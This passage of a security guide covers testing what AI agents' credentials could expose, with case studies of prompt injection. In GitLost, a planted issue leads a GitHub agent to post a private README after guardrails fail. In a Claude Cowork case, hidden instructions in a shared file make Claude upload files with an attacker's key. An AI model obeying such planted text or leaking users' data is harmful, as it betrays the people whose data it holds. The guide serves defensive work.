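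| A new scope or role | Check that credential's permissions and damage again; include promotions of employees whose accounts the agent borrows |
| A changed service | Check every credential the service issued |
| A new model | Search again for reachable credentials, and look for estimates that assume the agent won't do something |
| A new machine or environment | Repeat the whole search |
| A theft, or a canary alarm nobody can explain | Repeat the whole test, including the drill |

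Most of these changes need approval, so the company can add the test to the approval form. Changes to an outside service are harder to catch. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector a write action, and recommends blocking new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them.

### When Google's public keys became secrets

For years, Google told developers that its API keys were safe to publish. Websites used the keys to identify which project to bill, for example when showing a map. Google instructed Maps developers to paste the key into the page's code, where any visitor could read it, and stated in the security checklist for Firebase, its app-building service, that API keys weren't secret.

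Then Google launched the Gemini API, which accepted the same keys. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that if anyone enabled Gemini in a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys began to work for it without warning. New keys were unrestricted by default. A stranger could copy a key from a web page and use it to read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on the owner's account.

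Leon's team at Truffle Security searched an archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Some belonged to banks and security companies. One had been on a public Google page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites, and then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security published the findings in February 2026.

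Google has since changed how the keys work, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). It began blocking dormant keys on 7 May, and Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June. Keys created in Google AI Studio are now "auth keys", which are tied to a service account and work only with Gemini by default. Google also planned to stop accepting every older key for Gemini by September 2026, but the article doesn't confirm that it did. A team with an older key should therefore test it by asking Gemini for its list of models, as Leon did. If the request succeeds, the key still works.

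The fix came too late for some owners. Truffle Security heard from a small business with a $10,000 bill and from a developer who reported a $1 million bill.

A careful team could have checked its Maps key in 2022 and correctly recorded it as harmless, but the record would have become wrong as soon as a colleague enabled Gemini in the same project. Neither the key nor the website would have changed, so a test that runs only when the agent changes would have missed the problem. The team therefore also needs to recheck permissions on fixed dates. If the entry had read "Works with every API enabled in this project, now or later", the colleague would have seen the warning before enabling Gemini.

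### A new model with the same permissions

An estimate can also go wrong when the model behind an agent is upgraded, as happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent. Before deploying it, Clinton's team judged that the worst outcome would be mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted Slack channel. In November 2025, the company upgraded the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, with the same tools and permissions, and it then asked a coding agent over Slack to write a fix for the first time. The team revised the worst outcome to a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. Clinton counts the case as a success for the controls because a person had to review the change, which seems fair.

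But the route from Slack to the code already existed before the upgrade, because the coding agent accepted requests from the first agent. A thief with the first agent's Slack token could presumably have used it too. A team could have found the route then by checking which other systems act on messages from that account.

The estimate should therefore depend on what the credentials can reach, even if the current model seems cautious. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that official US definitions of an insider threat likewise depend on a person's access rather than their intent.

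If a team has followed this rule strictly, a new model shouldn't change the team's estimates. The test is still worth repeating because people rarely follow it strictly. A phrase such as "the agent would never do that" in the damage column means the estimate depends on the model.

### A schedule, and signs that nobody means it

For a company with a few agents, a reasonable schedule might be:

- **Every month:** set off each canary, and compare the inventory with the services' own lists of live tokens.
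- **Every three months:** recheck what each credential permits, and time the revocation of a different one.
- **Every year:** start again from a blank list, with someone who didn't make the last one.

An agent that can move money or change production systems needs more frequent checks, while one that reads public web pages and holds a single capped key could probably skip the quarterly drill.

The exercise has probably become a formality if the new list matches the old one even though the agent has gained three connectors. Another bad sign is that every drill uses the same token and takes place on a weekday morning with the one engineer who knows how to revoke it. The team should also worry if no test has ever led it to remove a permission, or if managers renew every accepted risk without questioning it.

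A manager can check whether the search for credentials is thorough. Before the next test, they can put a harmless new credential somewhere the agent can read, without telling the person who makes the list. If the list doesn't include it, the search wasn't done properly.

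## What the test does not show

The fictional company's signed decision covers what someone could do after stealing its agent's credentials. But an attacker can also get an agent to do harm with credentials that haven't been stolen, and several of the best protections against theft don't prevent this.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

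Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

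According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which it was using for each file. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets. The customer would give the compiler a ticket that identified the output file and gave the right to write to it. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no such ticket for it.

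A leaked-credential test would have found part of this problem, because anyone who asked what a thief could do with the compiler's permission would have noticed the billing file. But they might have decided that the permission was hard to steal and left it in place, even though any customer could misuse it by typing a file name.

### GitLost

An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it takes instructions in ordinary language and may find them in anything it reads. Levi's *GitLost* demonstrated this in July 2026 with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs an AI agent in response to events in a code repository. Levi works at Noma Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents.

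The workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue, which is a report or request posted on a repository's page. The agent read the issue and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. In a public repository, Noma Labs posted an issue that looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned the issue, and the agent fetched the README, or introductory file, from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but they failed after the researchers tried variations of the request.

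The researchers did not need a stolen credential or access to the private repository. Their demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but weak evidence of how often it would work.

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. Both seem partly right, because GitHub's guardrails failed and someone had given the workflow more access than it needed to answer a public issue.

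According to GitHub, a workflow needs a personal access token to read other repositories. The test would therefore have included a row showing that this token could read private code. Limiting the token to one repository would have prevented the leak, and Forkast reports that GitHub recommends this. The damage estimate is useful even when nobody steals a token, because a token's permissions also limit what a manipulated agent can do.

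The row would not have shown that strangers could influence the agent or that the agent could publish what it read. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi says the danger comes from combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. By default, a GitHub filter hides outsiders' posts from agents in public repositories. But a team that wants its agent to sort bug reports from the public has to turn the filter off.

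### How a broker can hide the problem

Moving the token out of the agent's reach would not have prevented GitLost, because GitHub had already designed its product that way. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months earlier, says its engineers wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". The agent runs in its own container, a separate gateway holds the GitHub token, and a proxy holds the key for the model. This protects the token well against theft, but the gateway will still use it when a manipulated agent requests a file.

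A team that searched only the agent's container would find nothing to steal and might record that the agent had passed. But the agent could still read every private repository it could read before.

GitHub's engineers warn that a manipulated agent can do harm without any secrets, and their system checks the agent's updates before publishing them. A team can limit the kinds and number of updates, and the software removes secrets and unwanted links. A single comment containing a private README could still pass all these checks. In the same article, GitHub promised further controls based on whether a repository is public or private, which would have been much more relevant to GitLost.

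The team should therefore keep a row for each credential held by a broker, with two damage estimates. One covers a thief who gets the credential from the broker. The other covers an attacker who can only influence the agent, so it depends on which requests the broker will forward.

A broker that evaluates each request can reduce the second estimate. Hartman proposes one that issues a separate token for each action. In Hartman's example, an attacker who takes over the agent after it has read some AWS metrics gets only a token for reading those metrics, which expires after 60 seconds. But the attacker could have the agent request its next token, since its normal job includes querying the database and posting in Slack. Hartman's broker would compare the request with the agent's usual behaviour and ask a person to approve riskier actions. It would probably catch a strange request but could miss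 a harmful one that looked like ordinary work.

### Where theft is worse than misuse

In GitLost, the attacker had to persuade a model, could use only the tools in the workflow, and left the evidence in a public comment. Someone with a copy of the same token could have downloaded every private repository it covered without using the agent.

A recent series of attacks shows how much more a thief can do. Zorz (2026) reports in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* that the security company Wiz recovered more than 13,500 malicious branches from over 850 compromised GitHub accounts. The attacker's software uses a stolen token to find every repository it can open, then adds a workflow that prints the repository's secrets to a log. It downloads the log and deletes the record of the run within seconds.

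Since July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflows in public repositories for approval, but it doesn't do this in private repositories, where Wiz saw the attacker's workflows run. An agent that used the same token only to summarise issues would have had no tool to do what the attacker did. In *Check your GitHub repos*, Zorz describes another attack that spread through stolen tokens and ran in more than 1,800 repositories.

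Theft can also give an attacker access for longer. GitGuardian (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a malicious repository redirect a developer's requests, including their Anthropic API key, to an attacker. The attacker could have kept using the key until someone revoked it.

| Safeguard | Against a manipulated agent | Against a thief with its token |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own caution | Helps, but can fail | No effect |
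| A short list of tools | Limits what the agent can do | No effect |
| Approval enforced by the harness | Stops unapproved actions | No effect |
| The agent's own logs | Record what it did | Record nothing |
| A broker that hides the token | Little effect unless it refuses the request | Prevents theft from the agent's environment |
| A short expiry date | Little effect, because the agent renews the token | Limits how long the thief has |
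| Fewer permissions on the token | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Approval enforced by the service | Stops unapproved actions | Stops unapproved actions |

Narrower permissions and approval at the service work in both cases, which is another reason to prefer them when the team can't do everything.

### Files sent out with the attacker's own key

Some attacks don't involve the victim's credentials. Anthropic describes one that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork. Cowork ran in a virtual machine (a sealed-off computer simulated in software) that could reach only approved internet addresses. These included Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work.

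The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic. The network filter checked only the destination, which was on the approved list, so it let the files through to the attacker's account.

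A leaked-credential test would have found nothing wrong. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, and Claude did not need them to read a folder the user had shared. The only key involved belonged to the attacker, so it could not have been on the user's list of credentials.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The check had to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from any other customer's software.

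Anthropic now regards approving an address as allowing everything that anyone can do there. This is more accurate than Clinton's claim that an agent limited to chosen domains cannot send data anywhere that an attacker controls, because the attacker may have an account at one of those domains. For each approved address, a team can check whether a stranger could receive files or messages there. A stranger almost certainly could at a code-hosting site or a file-sharing service.

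### Questions about the agent itself

To find these problems, a team has to ask about the agent as well as its credentials. Clinton lists four questions that Anthropic asks about a proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it read?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it acts against the company's intentions?
4. How well can the company observe what it does?

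Clinton considers the risks specific to agents close to zero if the answer to the first question is "nothing". But that answer is easy to give too quickly. Clinton's team gave it for the incident-response agent, which read only Anthropic's own logs and Slack. After the phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent out cloud credentials, staff shared the malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. Production logs can also contain text that outsiders typed into a website. Asking who could have written each piece of text is therefore safer than asking where the agent found it.

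The team can also ask about the agent's maximum completed effect, OpenAI's term for the worst the agent can do before another independent decision. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but customer data could still leave by another permitted route.

The decision also has to be independent, because a second agent that reads the same malicious text may be fooled in the same way. Anthropic also warns that one agent may trust another's output more than it would trust the original source.

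Suppose the fictional company now lets its support agent answer customers directly. The help-desk software that delivers the tickets also sends the replies, so the agent needs no new credential and the leaked-credential estimate stays the same. The other questions reveal a new problem:

| Question | Answer for the support agent | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| What could a thief do with its credentials? | Read 300 customer records at once and up to 900 in total, among other things | The damage from theft, which hasn't changed |
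| What untrusted content does it read? | Every ticket | Any customer can try to manipulate it |
| What can it do, and for whom? | Read customer records and write to customers in the company's name | It could send one customer another's data |
| What is the blast radius? | The records of everyone with an open ticket | A trick could expose as many records at once as a theft |
| What can the company observe? | The help desk stores each reply, but nobody reviews them | The first warning might be a complaint |
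| What is the maximum completed effect? | Private records reach a customer before anyone else makes a decision | Where the company needs a new control |

The company could have a person approve every reply. At 40 replies a day and two minutes each, this would take more than nine hours in a seven-day week, which is over a third of the 25 hours the agent saves.

A better fix would be to give the agent access only to the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling. The help desk would choose the record, and the database would refuse requests for any other. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the permission comes with the task and covers nothing else. It would also limit the damage from theft, since a stolen token would give access to one record instead of 300. The company can still reserve human approval for unusual replies, such as those with attachments.

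The leaked-credential test is still useful after someone has answered Clinton's questions about the agent, because they could answer all of them from the agent's official settings and never find a key like the one in the PocketOS case. The questions take much less time, though, so a company could ask them about every agent and save the full credential search for the most dangerous ones.

### Other limits and how to work around them

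The test ignores likelihood, but Clinton's first question helps a team judge it when deciding what to fix first.

Credentials stored by a vendor are harder to check. Drift's customers could see what the Drift tokens allowed in Salesforce, but had no easy way to find out where Salesloft kept those tokens. OpenAI makes vendors responsible for protecting the credentials they store, and customers responsible for limiting and checking the access they give. It recommends asking outside vendors for their threat models and past security audits.

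A customer can still estimate the damage by assuming that the vendor leaks everything. The exposure window is harder to estimate because the customer may depend on the vendor to detect a theft. The customer can ask which activity the vendor records and how customers can see it. In July 2026, for example, Clinton acknowledged that Anthropic's formal audit logs didn't cover Cowork, although administrators could send records of its tool calls to their own monitoring system.

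Analysts also miss threats. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two threat-modelling tools on the designs of two deliberately insecure applications. Microsoft's widely used tool identified threats covering 39 of the 70 known vulnerabilities and missed all ten in an AI customer-support feature. A tool that uses a language model covered 65, including those ten.

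The researchers built the second tool themselves and didn't penalise either tool for irrelevant threats. The second tool's score also combines two runs on one of the applications. Still, the result suggests that a method designed for older software can miss a whole category of problems. Each of the two runs also covered vulnerabilities that the other missed. One covered 54 of the application's 63 and the other covered 52, but together they covered 58.

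A team could get a similar benefit by having two people list an agent's credentials separately. Suppose one finds 18 and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 21. If the searches were independent and every credential was equally easy to find, the overlap gives an estimate of the total:

**18 × 15 ÷ 12 = 22.5**

There are probably one or two more keys to find. The number could be higher, because both people are likely to miss a well-hidden key. If their lists barely overlap, many keys are still unfound.

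For a large company, the most practical objection is the time the test takes. If each test takes two days, testing 300 agents takes 600 working days, or nearly three years for one person. The company can reduce this by testing one agent from each template and checking only how the others differ from it. Clinton warns that people go around security reviews when the approved route is slow. A company that demands a full test before every small experiment may end up with more agents that it doesn't know about.

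### Does threat modelling reduce incidents?

Most research on threat modelling measures how well people do the exercise, which is easier than measuring whether it prevents attacks. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes earlier work on STRIDE, Microsoft's method for identifying threats. That work measured the share of identified threats that were correct, the share of real threats that people found, and their productivity. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites research in which practitioners agreed that threat analysis makes a product more secure. Their opinion is some evidence, but people who have spent days on an exercise may overrate it.

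The best evidence from a real workplace comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 of its staff to start from an organisation's most important asset and work out what could disable it (*The Battle for New York*). Each person spent an hour learning the method and an hour applying it to their own job.

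The staff proposed 147 protective measures, 64% of which were new to the organisation. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 staff were using the method regularly. Over 120 days, the adopted measures blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to fixes for three previously unknown flaws in web servers.

The results are impressive for about two hours of training per person, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway. Other defences might also have stopped a blocked attempt later, so blocking it did not necessarily prevent an incident. According to Stevens's slides on *The Battle for New York*, participants may also have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted, and the organisation may not be typical.

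No published study appears to have measured whether the leaked-credential test reduces incidents. The New York results are mildly encouraging, but they concern a different method and predate today's AI agents. The fictional company's reduction from 20,000 exposed records to 900 means a theft would do less damage, but it doesn't necessarily mean there will be fewer thefts.

A company with hundreds of agents could collect better evidence by choosing at random which half to test first. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare after a few months, so the company could stage the same harmless theft and attempted manipulation against agents from both halves, then compare how far each attack got and how long it took someone to stop it.
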